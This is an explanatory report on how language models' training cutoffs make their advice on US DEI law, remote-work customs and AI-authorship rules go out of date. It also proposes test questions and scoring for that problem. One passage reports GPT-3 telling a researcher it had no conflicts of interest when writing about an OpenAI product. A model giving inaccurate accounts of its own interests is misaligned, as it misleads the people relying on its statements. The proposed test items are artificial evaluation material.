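Fagan's explanation is that GPT-4 had read about the ruling but had not been trained on it. He distinguishes "developmental" data, which permanently changes a model during training, from "non-developmental" data, which the model gets from the web or the user during a conversation. He argues that a model without developmental data on the ruling will very likely "miss the mark" when it uses the ruling. He expected the next version of GPT, trained after the ruling, to state the law correctly.

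Other evidence suggests that a model can get a new rule from text in its prompt, without retraining. *Translating Legalese* (2023), a paper on using AI to explain court opinions to the public, includes a plain-language summary of the Harvard ruling that correctly says the Court did not allow the two schools' use of race. The paper came out less than five months after the ruling, so the model that wrote the summary had probably finished training before the Court ruled. However, summarising an opinion is easier than applying it to a new case.

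GPT-4 may not have had the text of the decision. Fagan switched on web access but doesn't report which pages, if any, the model opened. The model warned about developments after 2021, which would be odd if it had just read a decision from 2023. If it never retrieved the decision, it failed at searching, and the result is little evidence of how well a model can use a ruling it has read.

GPT-4 could also have recognised the case from its training. Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard in 2014, and in 2019 a federal judge ruled that Harvard's admissions process "survives strict scrutiny", the toughest constitutional test. *AI and Holistic Review* (2019) suggested that other universities would use that judgment as a guide to future practice. An appeals court upheld the ruling in November 2020. Text from before GPT-4's cutoff described *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* as a case that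 Harvard had won. A draft that cited the case in support of considering race would have repeated that earlier outcome.

This seems the most likely explanation, because it accounts for both the correct name and the wrong conclusion. If it is right, the training cutoff mattered, as Fagan says, but pasting the 2023 opinion into the prompt might be a simpler remedy. GPT-4 may also have read the opinion and still applied the older rule, much as Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI contradicted its own articles on *Dobbs*. Fagan reports only one draft for each prompt, so the experiment can't show which explanation is correct. Saving the pages the model retrieved, then repeating the second prompt with the opinion attached, would have distinguished between them.

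### What changed for employers

The Harvard ruling did not directly change the law on hiring. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race or sex, and *Grutter*'s reasoning about diverse student bodies did not cover them. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) explains that an employer with a voluntary affirmative-action plan had to show a "manifest imbalance" in its workforce, keep the plan temporary and avoid unnecessary harm to other workers' rights. If a model tells a manager to choose a Black candidate simply because the team lacks diversity, its training cutoff does not explain the error, because that advice was also wrong in 2021.

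Several other things did change for employers, and only some of them were laws.

| Date | Event | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| July to October 2024 | Large companies, from John Deere to Toyota, cut back diversity programmes | Custom |
| 21 January 2025 | President Trump orders an end to diversity programmes that the government deems illegal | Federal contractors' duties, and enforcement priorities for everyone else |
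| 19 March 2025 | The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) explains how diversity programmes can break the law | Emphasis, but no new rule |
| 5 June 2025 | Supreme Court decides *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* | Law, in some parts of the country |
| 26 March 2026 | Trump bars contractors from "racially discriminatory DEI activities" | Federal contractors' duties |
| 30 June 2026 | EEOC withdraws its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action | Official guidance |

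DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion. The January 2025 order revoked a 1965 order that had required federal contractors to take affirmative action. Contractors must now certify that they run no illegal diversity programmes, and those that certify falsely can face heavy penalties for defrauding the government. But the order did not define an illegal programme, and a president cannot change Title VII by order.

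*Ames* changed the law, but less than its publicity might suggest. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that her employer had passed her over in favour of gay colleagues. Some federal courts had required workers from majority groups to produce extra evidence at the start of such a case. The Supreme Court unanimously ended that requirement, so the same standard now applies to everyone. The decision made these cases easier to bring where courts had used the stricter test, but it did not ban any kind of diversity programme.

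The EEOC, which enforces Title VII, had only two members in March 2025, too few to adopt new guidance. It could issue only "technical assistance", which applies existing policy to new examples (Mondaq's *EEOC and Department of Justice Issue Technical Assistance on DEI*). The examples included employee groups limited to a certain race or sex, and training sessions that separate workers on those grounds (NT Lakis' *EEOC Publishes First Guidance on DEI-Related Discrimination in the Workplace*). EEOC's *What to Do If You Experience Discrimination Related to DEI at Work* (2026), the current copy of the shorter document, adds that the law may protect an employee who objects to a diversity training, provided the employee gives specific facts to show why the training is discriminatory. The Justice Department, which helped issue the advice, presented it as a reminder of "longstanding legal prohibitions".

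The withdrawal of June 2026 went further. The EEOC rescinded a 1979 rule that had told employers how to adopt lawful affirmative-action plans, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *DEI Task Force Update (August 11, 2026)*. But the agency can't overrule the Supreme Court decisions of 1979 and 1987 that allowed such plans. An employer with a plan has lost the agency's support, but a court would still have to decide whether the plan is legal.

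### Enforcement and fashion

Federal agencies have changed the kinds of cases they pursue more than the number. The law firm Littler (2026) counted about 97 EEOC lawsuits on substantive issues in the year to September 2026, similar to the year before. But Littler's *What does the EEOC’s increased focus on DEI mean for employers?* (2026) reports that the agency now gives priority to what lawyers used to call "reverse discrimination" cases.

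The EEOC has investigated whether Nike discriminated against white workers, and alleges that the company set racial quotas for its workforce and linked executives' pay to them (KJK's *EEOC Enforcement Action Against Nike Signals Increased Scrutiny of DEI Programs* (2026)). In May 2026 the agency sued the New York Times on behalf of a white man who didn't get a promotion, arguing that the paper's diversity goals had influenced the decision (Gibson Dunn's *DEI Task Force Update (May 6, 2026)*). The Justice Department has reached settlements with IBM for about $17 million (Gibson Dunn's *DEI Task Force Update (April 13, 2026)*) and with Accenture for $25 million (Law360's *Accenture Pays $25M To End DOJ's Suit Over DEI Practices*). These cases show that some practices have become riskier. However, an allegation or a settlement doesn't establish that a practice is illegal, because no court has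 ruled on it.

Agencies have also stopped pursuing some claims that the law still allows. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can break the law with a rule that treats everyone alike but excludes one group far more than others without a good business reason. Congress wrote this into Title VII in 1991. The EEOC has dropped a case against the convenience-store chain Sheetz over criminal background checks, according to a New York Times report that Gibson Dunn summarises. Advice from a model that employers can now ignore disparate impact would be wrong, because workers can still sue under Title VII.

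Some companies began to scale back their diversity programmes before the government acted. Nine companies on a list by Gibson Dunn announced changes in 2024, often soon after critical posts on social media. John Deere announced its changes one week after the first post about the company. Others refused to make changes, including Costco, whose board defended its programmes. In January 2025, more than 98% of Costco shareholder votes went against a proposal to review the programmes' risks.

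Surveys suggest that most employers have kept some kind of programme. *DEI Isn't Dead* (Hill, 2026) reports that 80% of US organisations remain committed to workplace inclusion, but "committed" could describe a company that has kept everything or only a renamed training course. Law firms have become quieter about diversity but continue much of their work on recruiting and promotion (Law360 Pulse, *What's Next As Law Firms Go Quiet On Diversity Data*). If other employers have done the same, a model trained on public announcements could overestimate how much diversity work has ended.

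A disagreement about fairness underlies these changes. Opponents of diversity programmes argue that the law protects individuals, not groups. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, says that even collecting workforce statistics may encourage employers to discriminate to correct an imbalance. Supporters reply that neutral rules can leave the effects of past exclusion in place, and civil rights groups say that the EEOC needs those statistics to find discrimination. Nineteen states and Washington, D.C., are suing over the March 2026 order, arguing that its vagueness disrupts lawful efforts to prevent discrimination.

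### Recommending too much and forbidding too much

A model can give an employer or a university bad advice by recommending a practice that is now unlawful or risky, or by describing lawful work as illegal. The answers below are invented examples.

| Question in late 2026 | Too permissive | Too strict | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a college consider race in admissions? | Yes, as one factor among many | No, and it must ignore essays that mention race | No, but it can consider what an applicant's experiences show about them |
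| Can a company have a women's network? | Yes, and it can exclude men | No, such groups are illegal | Yes, if it is open to everyone |
| Can a company set diversity goals? | Yes, and it should tie bonuses to them | No, any goal is illegal | A goal isn't automatically illegal, but it can become evidence in a discrimination case |

The answer that colleges may consider race in admissions was correct until June 2023, and it is the only one that is clearly outdated in law. Tying bonuses to diversity goals was fashionable advice around 2021, and the main change since then is the risk. AGG's *DEI Enforcement Update* puts programmes restricted by race or sex at the top of its list of risks. The law firm Gould + Ratner advises employers to open such programmes to all eligible employees or be ready to justify the restriction. Neither firm advises employers to abandon diversity work.

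The strict answers may become more common as models learn from news about the backlash. In February 2026 an appeals court lifted an injunction against Trump's diversity orders. The judges considered only whether the orders were unconstitutional on their face, and did not decide whether any particular programme was lawful (CalChamber's *Fourth Circuit Court Vacates Injunction Against DEI Executive Orders* (2026)), but a hasty reader could take the decision to mean that diversity programmes are illegal.

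News reports can make the same mistake, and a search-enabled model may repeat it. 720 The Voice's *EEOC Votes To End Workplace Diversity Reporting Rule* (2026) reported in July that the EEOC had voted to end the rule requiring companies to report the make-up of their workforce. The agency had voted only to propose ending it, and the public comment period had not yet begun. An employer who relied on the headline might have stopped preparing a report that was still required. The station tagged the article as "ai-assisted", but that doesn't show whether software or an editor introduced the mistake.

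Some questions have no settled answer for a model to learn. In August 2026 the Justice Department accused Duke University's law school of using essays and other information to preserve racial preferences after the Harvard ruling. Reviewers had tagged features, such as receiving a federal grant for low-income students, that the department says often correlate with race. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* explains that a college can use factors that look neutral to favour a racial group or to keep one out. The department's finding is not a court ruling. A model should therefore tell a college that it may consider essays about race, but that the government is challenging how at least one school used them.

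The EEOC withdrew its 1979 affirmative-action guidelines on 30 June 2026. That was after the training cutoffs of Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, and on the last day of the month Anthropic gives as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.1. Any of these models could therefore still describe the guidelines as current when answering without outside sources. That autumn, the EEOC also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines on disparate impact (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

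Fagan's experiment gives no error rate for either kind of bad advice, and it did not cover employers. Tests of models in hiring often have them rank CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, which measures whether a model discriminates, not whether its advice on diversity programmes is out of date. A test of that advice would need questions that specify a date and cover both banned and permitted practices. If the questions covered only banned practices, a model that called every diversity programme illegal would get a perfect score.

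## Is models' advice on remote and hybrid work out of date?

In most countries, employers' rules and colleagues' habits, rather than laws, determine whether an accountant should come to the office on Fridays or turn on the camera in a meeting. The pandemic changed many of these habits within weeks, and some have since changed back.

### How much people work from home

Before 2020, most office staff worked in an office and needed a reason to work elsewhere. Estimates of how many people worked from home depend on the question asked. The Japan Times (2020) reports that 5.7% of US workers gave home as their workplace in answer to a 2019 census question about commuting, while more than 20% told the Bureau of Labor Statistics that they worked at home at least some of the time.

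In April 2020, a Gallup poll found that 51% of employees were fully remote, according to Fortune (2024). Another survey that month put the share working at home at 48.7%, but The Japan Times points out that it left out the huge numbers of people who couldn't work from home and had just lost their jobs or gone on unpaid leave.

Barrero, Bloom and colleagues have surveyed US workers every month since May 2020, and their *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (2026) provides the best long series. The table shows the percentage of full paid workdays that people worked from home. The 2026 figures cover only part of the year.

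| Year | High school or less | Some college | Four-year degree | Graduate degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 31.4 | 39.0 | 54.5 | 59.0 |
| 2021 | 23.9 | 30.1 | 40.0 | 43.6 |
| 2022 | 20.3 | 27.6 | 37.2 | 39.5 |
| 2023 | 20.1 | 25.9 | 34.8 | 36.0 |
| 2024 | 20.3 | 25.1 | 33.8 | 36.0 |
| 2025 | 20.8 | 23.9 | 33.2 | 34.5 |
| 2026 | 19.1 | 23.1 | 30.8 | 32.7 |

Barrero and colleagues say these patterns have been stabilising since about 2023. That seems right for people who didn't go beyond high school, but the figure for people with a four-year degree has fallen every year. Across all workers, about 26% of paid days in July 2026 were worked at home, compared with 7% in 2019. SQ Magazine's *Remote Work Statistics* takes the 2019 figure from the same research project. Over the year to August 2026, 62% of full-time employees worked entirely on site, 26% had a hybrid arrangement and 12% were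 fully remote.

Many large employers ordered staff back during this period. The video-call company Zoom did so in 2023, and Amazon told its office staff to come in five days a week from January 2025. The US president gave federal employees a similar order that month. The national share of workers who work at home changed much less than the headlines suggest. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 17.9% of workers did some paid work at home in the October 2022 survey week. The share peaked at 23.8% two years later and was still 22.6% in March 2026.

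Office attendance can rise without ending hybrid work, because people who already come in may come in more often. *Return-to-Office Gained New Momentum in First Half of 2026* (Davis, 2026) reports that US office visits rose 6% between January and June. By September, an expert quoted in Mortgage Professional's *The return to office is complete* (2026) was calling work from home "essentially done". A search-enabled model that relied on that article could tell a user that remote work is over, even though Americans were still working about a quarter of their paid days from home.

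### Five customs and what a model would have learned

A model may give outdated advice on office life, either as if everyone works in an office, as in 2019, or as if everyone is at home and avoiding contact, as in 2020. The table sketches the advice that was probably common in the newest part of a model's training text. Apart from the first row, it is a rough reconstruction not based on statistics.

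| Custom | Text up to 2019 | Text up to 2021 | Text up to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking to work from home | A favour, best requested with a good reason | The default for much office work | Often normal for part of the week, if the employer allows it |
| Cameras in meetings | Seldom an issue, since most meetings were in person | Keep it on to show that you're paying attention, though it is tiring | Depends on the team and the meeting |
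| Messages after hours | Answer if your manager expects it | Set limits, now that home is also the office | Set limits, and check whether the law protects you |
| Handshakes | Offer a firm one | Avoid them | Usually fine again, but don't insist |
| Working with a cold | Go in unless you feel really ill | Stay away, even with a mild cough | Work from home if you can |

A model trained on text up to 2024 has also learned from older text, which may outweigh the newest. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned of the risk of "enshrining temporary values and norms" from when a developer collects the training data. The pandemic produced so much writing about remote work that a newer model might lean toward the norms of 2021 rather than those of 2019.

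Some countries now have laws on after-hours work messages, which were previously left to custom. Since 2017, French companies with at least 50 employees have had to negotiate with staff over a "right to disconnect". Australia went further on 26 August 2024, when employees gained the right to ignore out-of-hours contact from their employer unless doing so is unreasonable. The law applied to small businesses a year later.

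The Australian law makes it possible to distinguish an outdated answer from an ordinary error. If a model tells someone at a large company in Sydney that the law doesn't protect them when they ignore a late message, its answer is outdated, because that was true until August 2024. If it says that their manager may not text them at night, that is an ordinary error, because the law protects employees who don't reply but doesn't forbid the message.

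The law on asking to work from home has also changed in Great Britain. Since April 2024, employees have had the right from their first day, instead of after 26 weeks, to make a formal request for flexible working. Employers can still refuse for business reasons.

### Tests of models on office life

*BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing models' views on remote work. The researchers asked ten models whether remote work is more productive than office work, and separately whether the reverse is true, and required an answer from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". They repeated each statement 30 times in each of 12 languages, varying the surrounding instructions, and converted the answers to a scale from −2 (for the office) to +2 (for remote work).

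All ten models leaned toward remote work, with scores from +0.34 for GLM-4.7 Flash to +0.94 for GPT-5.2. Several rejected the pro-office claim more readily than they endorsed the pro-remote claim. Qwen3-235B, for example, scored 1.06 for rejecting the pro-office claim and only 0.07 for endorsing the pro-remote one. The GLM-4.7 Flash score is weak evidence because the model gave no clear opinion 55% of the time.

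This lean could be left over from text written in 2020 and 2021, but that explanation is less convincing because all ten models in the same study also preferred a four-day week to a five-day one, and the four-day week has never been the usual arrangement. A general tendency to favour what many employees want would explain both results. Guey and colleagues also cite earlier work that found a left-of-centre lean in most chatbots. Either way, a belief about which arrangement is more productive is different from advice about what a particular employer expects.

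Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, tested something closer to everyday advice. In their game, people and models played a human-resources officer who had to write difficult emails. In one of the five scenarios, the officer had to persuade a software engineer to accept a return-to-office order, although he had joined on the promise of remote work, lived far from the office and had a new baby. Across all scenarios, the two best models succeeded 48% and 54% of the time, compared with 23.5% for people. Another model, GPT-4o, judged the emails, so these scores may reflect the kind of email a model rates highly.

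The scenario describes the new policy in full, so it can't show what the models would have assumed about office attendance without that description. The models' task is also to persuade, whereas a real adviser might first check whether the company could lawfully withdraw its promise.

Models can be very good at judging everyday manners in one place and time. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate various behaviours were, such as laughing during a job interview. GPT-4.5 predicted the average ratings more accurately than any participant's own ratings did. Two of its ten largest errors were overestimates of how appropriate people found writing and drinking water during a job interview.

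Those ratings all date from January 2023, and none of the situations involved remote work. But the method comes from a 1974 study by Price and Bouffard, so where the two sets of ratings overlap, researchers could check whether a model's answers are closer to those from 1974 or 2023.

Models do much worse at distinguishing between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with survey ratings of 150 scenarios in 90 societies. On average, the models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the US was the second-closest match for the fourth. Someone in Osaka who asks about office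 manners without naming Japan may therefore get roughly American advice, which a tester could mistake for outdated advice.

None of these four studies compared models that differed only in their training cutoff. None tested whether models answering an open question about work assume that the user goes to an office.

### Why the advice is seldom plainly wrong

Working customs vary so much between industries that most advice about remote work suits some workers. Advice to ask for two days a week at home, for example, is reasonable for a bank analyst but useless to a cook. In June 2026, 52.5% of US workers in finance did some work at home, compared with 3.9% in hotels and restaurants, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *52.5 percent of workers in financial activities teleworked in June 2026* (2026).

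Neighbouring countries can also move in different directions. The share of Canadians who usually worked mostly from home fell to 17.4% in May 2025, its fourth yearly decline in a row (HCAMag, *How many workers are still working from home?*). In the US, the share of people who did some or all of their work at home on the days they worked was 34% in 2022 (Axios, *Remote work continues to thrive*, 2026) and 35% in 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *American Time Use Survey*, 2026).

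Even within one company, the written policy may differ from what people do. In *Remote Work from the Office*, Emanuel and Harrington (2026) say one reason colleagues still meet on screen is that some staff ignore attendance rules. In their survey of college-educated Americans, people spent roughly half of their in-office days entirely on Zoom calls or working alone. Advice about cameras can therefore still help someone whose employer has ordered everyone back.

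Norms for remote and hybrid work changed without an official date, so a critic can seldom prove that the old advice is wrong. A model can also avoid the problem by telling users to check their employer's policy. That advice won't go out of date, but it doesn't help someone whose employer has no policy on cameras or handshakes.

Factual claims about work are easier to check. Emanuel and Harrington write that about one in four US workers is now fully remote. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People at work by telework status* shows that 22.4% did at least some of their work at home in 2025, and only 10.5% did all of it there. A model that repeated the "one in four" claim would be making an ordinary factual error.

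Models may also change the customs they advise on. Barrero and colleagues find that hybrid workers use AI more than people who are always on site. Nguyen and colleagues found that people's emails became more formal and more empathetic when models rewrote them. If enough people send such emails, colleagues could come to expect that style, and the models' advice would then be correct partly because people had followed it.

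### A small test of the cutoff

To isolate the effect of the cutoff, researchers could train three models of the same size and design on equal amounts of text ending in 2019, 2021 and 2024, then use the same examples, none of them about work, to teach all three to answer questions. Training a recent model further on old text would not be enough, since Drinkall and colleagues found that a model trained this way still treated "COVID-19" as a familiar term.

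Each model would answer five questions without search, several times each:

1. I'm about to start as an accountant at a 500-person firm in Chicago. Should I ask to work from home two days a week?
2. My team in Chicago has a weekly video call with six people. Should I keep my camera on?
3. I work for a 200-person company in Sydney. My manager has texted me at 9 pm about something that can wait. Does the law protect me if I don't reply until morning?
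4. I have a job interview at an office in Chicago tomorrow. Should I offer to shake hands?
5. I have a mild cold, an office job in Chicago and a work laptop. Should I go in tomorrow?

The four Chicago questions have no single correct answer, so the scoring should reflect how far people agree. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) took a similar approach, comparing chatbots' advice with the choices of ten people per scenario, and found the largest gaps where people were most divided. Here, 100 Chicago office workers could choose among three possible answers to each question. A model's score would be the share of workers who chose the same answer. If 70 would offer a handshake, 25 would wait for the interviewer to offer and 5 would avoid one, a model that advised offering a handshake would score 0.70 and a model that advised avoiding one would score 0.05. The Sydney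 question has a legal answer, so a model would score 1 for describing the right to disconnect correctly and 0 otherwise.

The researchers should call a Chicago answer outdated only if fewer than 20 of the 100 workers choose it now and most staff handbooks and advice columns from an earlier year recommended it. For Sydney, the answer would have to match the law as it stood before August 2024.

The test also needs five questions about customs that haven't changed, such as whether to warn an interviewer that you're running late. If the 2024 model gives better answers than the 2019 model only on the changed customs, the cutoff is the likely reason. With five questions, the test could detect only a consistent effect. If each model were equally likely to give the better answer to each question, the newer one would do better on all five by luck once in 32 tries ($0.5^5$).

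Anyone could ask the chatbots of late 2026 the same questions. The scores would show how well the chatbots' advice fits current customs, but not whether their training cutoffs caused any mismatch.

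## Do models know the rules on using and disclosing AI-generated work?

The rules on AI-generated work were a response to language models themselves. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, journals, universities and courts had almost no rules about chatbots, so a model with a 2021 cutoff had almost none to learn. The only outdated answer it could give was that no such rules existed, which stopped being true in January 2023.

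Institutions have since revised many of their first rules, so a model trained a little later could have learned the strict rules of early 2023 but not the milder ones that replaced them.

### The journals' first rules

By January 2023 several research papers listed ChatGPT as an author, and journals responded within weeks. Lee (2023), in *Can an artificial intelligence chatbot be the author of a scholarly article?*, quotes Nature's rule. Under this rule, a language model cannot be an author because nobody can hold it accountable for the work, but researchers may use one if they document this in the paper. Science was stricter, refusing to accept ChatGPT as an author and barring any text it had generated. In November 2023, Science dropped the ban on generated text and asked authors to disclose their use of AI instead.

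Medical editors focused on responsibility. In *JoGH policy on the use of artificial intelligence in scholarly manuscripts*, Marušić (2023) adopted the World Association of Medical Editors' recommendations at the Journal of Global Health and argued that a chatbot can't approve a final manuscript, answer for its content or sign a conflict-of-interest statement. Kirsten Bibbins-Domingo, the editor of JAMA, told the American Medical Association that ChatGPT is "like any other tool" and that authors should report using it. JAMA's group of journals made disclosure compulsory in August 2023 and the BMJ's group did so in April 2024, according to MedPage Today (2026).

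The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where many AI researchers publish, barred AI-generated text from its 2023 submissions unless it was part of an experiment. Authors could still use a model to polish their own writing. *The Use and Perceptions of AI Chatbots in Medical Research* describes the conference's policy through 2025 as one that allowed limited assistance, held authors responsible for the result and did not let models be listed as authors.

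*Policies on artificial intelligence chatbots among academic publishers* found that only 56 of 162 publishers had a public policy by December 2023. Of those, 42 let authors use chatbots and none let them list a chatbot as a co-author. These publishers agreed on authorship from the start but differed on use, so a model is more likely to be out of date on the rules for use.

### What GPT-3 and ChatGPT answered about authorship

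In 2022, before any of these rules, the Swedish researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström had GPT-3 write a short paper about itself. The journal's submission form had a question about whether all authors agreed to publication, so Thunström asked GPT-3 whether it agreed to be first author. It answered yes, and also that it had no conflicts of interest. Thunström describes this in *We Asked GPT-3 to Write an Academic Paper about Itself*, published in Scientific American.

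The first answer broke no rule about chatbots, because none existed. It also had a precedent. Lee notes that in 2019 Springer Nature published a book on lithium-ion batteries under the name of an algorithm, Beta Writer. The second answer was wrong under conflict-of-interest rules, which are much older than chatbots. A human author employed by OpenAI would have had to declare that job when writing about an OpenAI product.

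ChatGPT apparently gave the opposite answer on authorship in 2023. According to the title of the AMA's article, ChatGPT agrees that it shouldn't be listed as an author in JAMA. That answer matched the new rules, which ChatGPT couldn't have learned because its training text ended in 2021.

OpenAI's second round of training is a more likely reason, because it taught ChatGPT to describe itself as a program without opinions or legal standing. The wording of the questions may have mattered too, since "Do you agree?" encourages a yes. There is only one reported answer from each model. A model could also have worked out the answer from older rules in its training data. Medical journals required every author to approve the final text and take responsibility for it long before anyone applied those requirements to a chatbot.

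### Courts, copyright and labelling laws

In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers submitted a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the answer was yes. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. ChatGPT's answer was an ordinary error that a later training cutoff would not have prevented.

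*Mata* did not ban AI in legal work, though it is easy to misread that way. The judge wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, and punished the lawyers under an existing duty to check what they file. Other judges did write new rules. In Texas, Judge Brantley Starr required lawyers to certify either that AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked what it drafted. A federal appeals court proposed a similar rule for its region in November 2023 but abandoned it the following June. Whether lawyers must disclose AI use depends on the court and sometimes on the judge, so a model's answer that American courts in general require it is wrong.

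The main principle in US copyright, that only a human can be an author, was already in place. Lee describes how the US Copyright Office refused on this ground to register an image credited to a program called Creativity Machine, a decision it upheld in 2022. A model with a 2021 cutoff could therefore have correctly answered that nobody owns the US copyright in a picture made entirely by a machine. Its training data could not have included the guidance of 16 March 2023, which tells applicants to disclose any AI-generated material beyond a trivial amount and to claim only the human part.

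In January 2025 the US Copyright Office added that, with current tools, writing prompts does not give a person enough control to be the author of the output. Someone who selects, arranges or changes the output can still own that contribution, so saying that "AI art can't be copyrighted" is too strict, as it was in 2023. Other countries may differ. Lee reports that India and Canada each accepted a registration that named a painting app as co-author, though a court could still reject the co-authorship claim.

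Governments have also started to require labels. China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its disclosure duties. Under one of them, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility.

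All the late-2026 models have training cutoffs before that date, but the law had been in their training text for up to two years. Such a model can probably describe the duty, but as one that has not yet taken effect. Unless it is given the current date, it may advise a publisher that there is still time to prepare.

### Coursework

New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks in January 2023 and reversed that decision in May. In July the Russell Group, which represents 24 leading British universities, published principles that accept AI in teaching and commit its members to showing students how to use it ethically.

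Individual courses had to set their own rules. *Chatbot-supported Thesis Writing* (2023) describes a bachelor's student whose supervisors encouraged the use of ChatGPT and asked for a record of the conversations, although the examination regulations did not fully cover such tools. *Experiences from Integrating Large Language Model Chatbots into the Classroom* (2024) describes a university course whose students had their own chatbot. They could ask it for the kind of help a teaching assistant would give, but having it complete an assignment counted as plagiarism.

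Students were confused about which uses of AI counted as cheating. *Accused* (2023), a study of how students reacted to allegations of using ChatGPT, quotes one who wanted to know whether it was cheating to have ChatGPT rephrase an essay based on their own research. Universities differed on whether it was.

None of these studies recorded what a chatbot said when a student asked it about the rules. A later training cutoff would help only a little, and a web search might also help only a little, because teachers often post course policies on platforms that only their students can open. A model that answers "universities ban this" or "universities allow this" is guessing. Telling the student to check the course policy is the correct answer here, particularly if the model adds that editing, brainstorming and writing whole paragraphs may fall under different rules.

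### Who signs a proof that a model found?

The 2023 agreement that a model can't be an author became harder to maintain in 2026, when models began to produce research that experts wanted to publish. *What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, describes a physics paper with an unusual co-author, and Scientific American reports on two cryptography papers that appeared on the same day. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic sign their models' results.

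| Work from 2026 | Who signs | How the model is credited |
|---|---|---|
| Physics paper, February | Four physicists and an OpenAI employee | The employee signs "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2 |
| Two papers on the same cryptography result | The researchers | As the source of the core ideas |
| OpenAI's mathematics papers | OpenAI | The company is the author |
| Anthropic's mathematics papers | Claude | The model is the author |

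Many mathematicians object to the last two. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, dated 2 June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, says that people who take credit for a result are also responsible for its correctness. It asks researchers to disclose every AI tool they use and not to list AI systems as authors, according to The Next Web.

In a statement quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, OpenAI accepts responsibility for its proofs but argues that putting human names on a proof generated entirely by a machine would misrepresent who did the work. This is a fair point about honesty, and Lee made a similar one in 2023. But it doesn't require listing the model as an author, since a paper can state where the proof came from, as the cryptography papers do. Silicon Reckoner, which supports the declaration, concedes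 that human authorship is a political choice about accountability rather than a consequence of what "author" means.

Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, suggests a compromise in which OpenAI can sign work done with a model that nobody else has. Once the company releases the model, the blog would treat it as a tool, and researchers would only need to disclose that they used it. The ACM, the main professional body for computing, requires each author to be an identifiable human being and does not allow collective authorship, so it would accept neither company's practice.

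A chatbot asked in late 2026 whether an AI can be an author should therefore say that most journals forbid it, but that two of the companies best placed to test the rule don't follow it in their own papers. "No" is still correct for anyone submitting to Nature or an ACM journal.

### A custom that formed in a few months

Disclosure in mathematics has changed even faster than authorship.

| When in 2026 | Papers | Share that disclose AI use |
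|---|---|---|
| April | Mathematics preprints | 4% |
| August | Mathematics preprints | 25% |
| 14 to 18 September | 152 preprints in two fields | 40% |
| Late November | New mathematics papers | About half |

The figures for April and August come from Epoch AI's *AI in math* and the last from Quanta. The September figure comes from *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026), for which De Bie opened every new preprint in classical analysis and representation theory for a week. Of the 152 papers, 53 reported using AI for the mathematics, 8 reported using it only for other purposes such as language, and 6 stated that no AI was used. The other 85 had no statement, so their authors may or may not have used AI. The counts differ in method and coverage, so they don't form a single series, and they can't separate growing disclosure from growing use. Still, one series rose from 4% to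 25% within four months, which is hard to dismiss.

GPT-6 Astra's training data ends in April 2026. If it said without searching that mathematicians seldom disclose AI use, its answer would be accurate for April but out of date by the autumn. It also can't have learned from training about the Leiden Declaration, which came out in June. Springer has told the editors of a journal on whose board De Bie serves that it plans to make AI statements compulsory for new submissions by the end of the year, and none of the late-2026 models can have learned this from training.

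AI disclosure statements still have no standard form. De Bie recommends that authors name the model and the theorem it helped with, or say explicitly that they used no AI. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements. The paper opens with one that lists four uses of GPT-5.6 Sol, including recalling forgotten words. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), a survey of researchers, notes that institutions increasingly require disclosure but don't agree on how to word it.

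In the rest of science, rules have had much less effect. He and Bu (2025) found that 70% of 5,114 journals had a policy on AI, usually requiring disclosure, but that the use of AI writing tools grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reported that only 76 of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 disclosed such use. A model would therefore learn from the journals' instructions that disclosure is compulsory, and from the papers that researchers almost never do it.

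### Do later models repeat the early bans?

There seems to be no published test of whether models know the rules on using and disclosing AI-generated work. The models most likely to give an outdated rule have cutoffs between the first bans and their revision. Claude Opus 3, with training data up to August 2023, could have learned that Science barred text from ChatGPT, but not that the journal lifted the ban in November 2023. Newer models could have learned both, but the older rule may well take up more of their training text because the ban was international news and the revision was not.

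Three questions would be enough for a first check:

| Question | Answer in early 2023 | Answer since November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| May a paper in Science include text from ChatGPT? | No | Yes, if the authors disclose it |
| May a paper in Nature include text from ChatGPT? | Yes, if the authors document it | Yes, if the authors document it |
| May either journal list ChatGPT as an author? | No | No |

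A model that had learned only the early rules would get just the first question wrong. A model that had simply learned to be cautious about AI would probably get the second wrong too, which would be an ordinary error.

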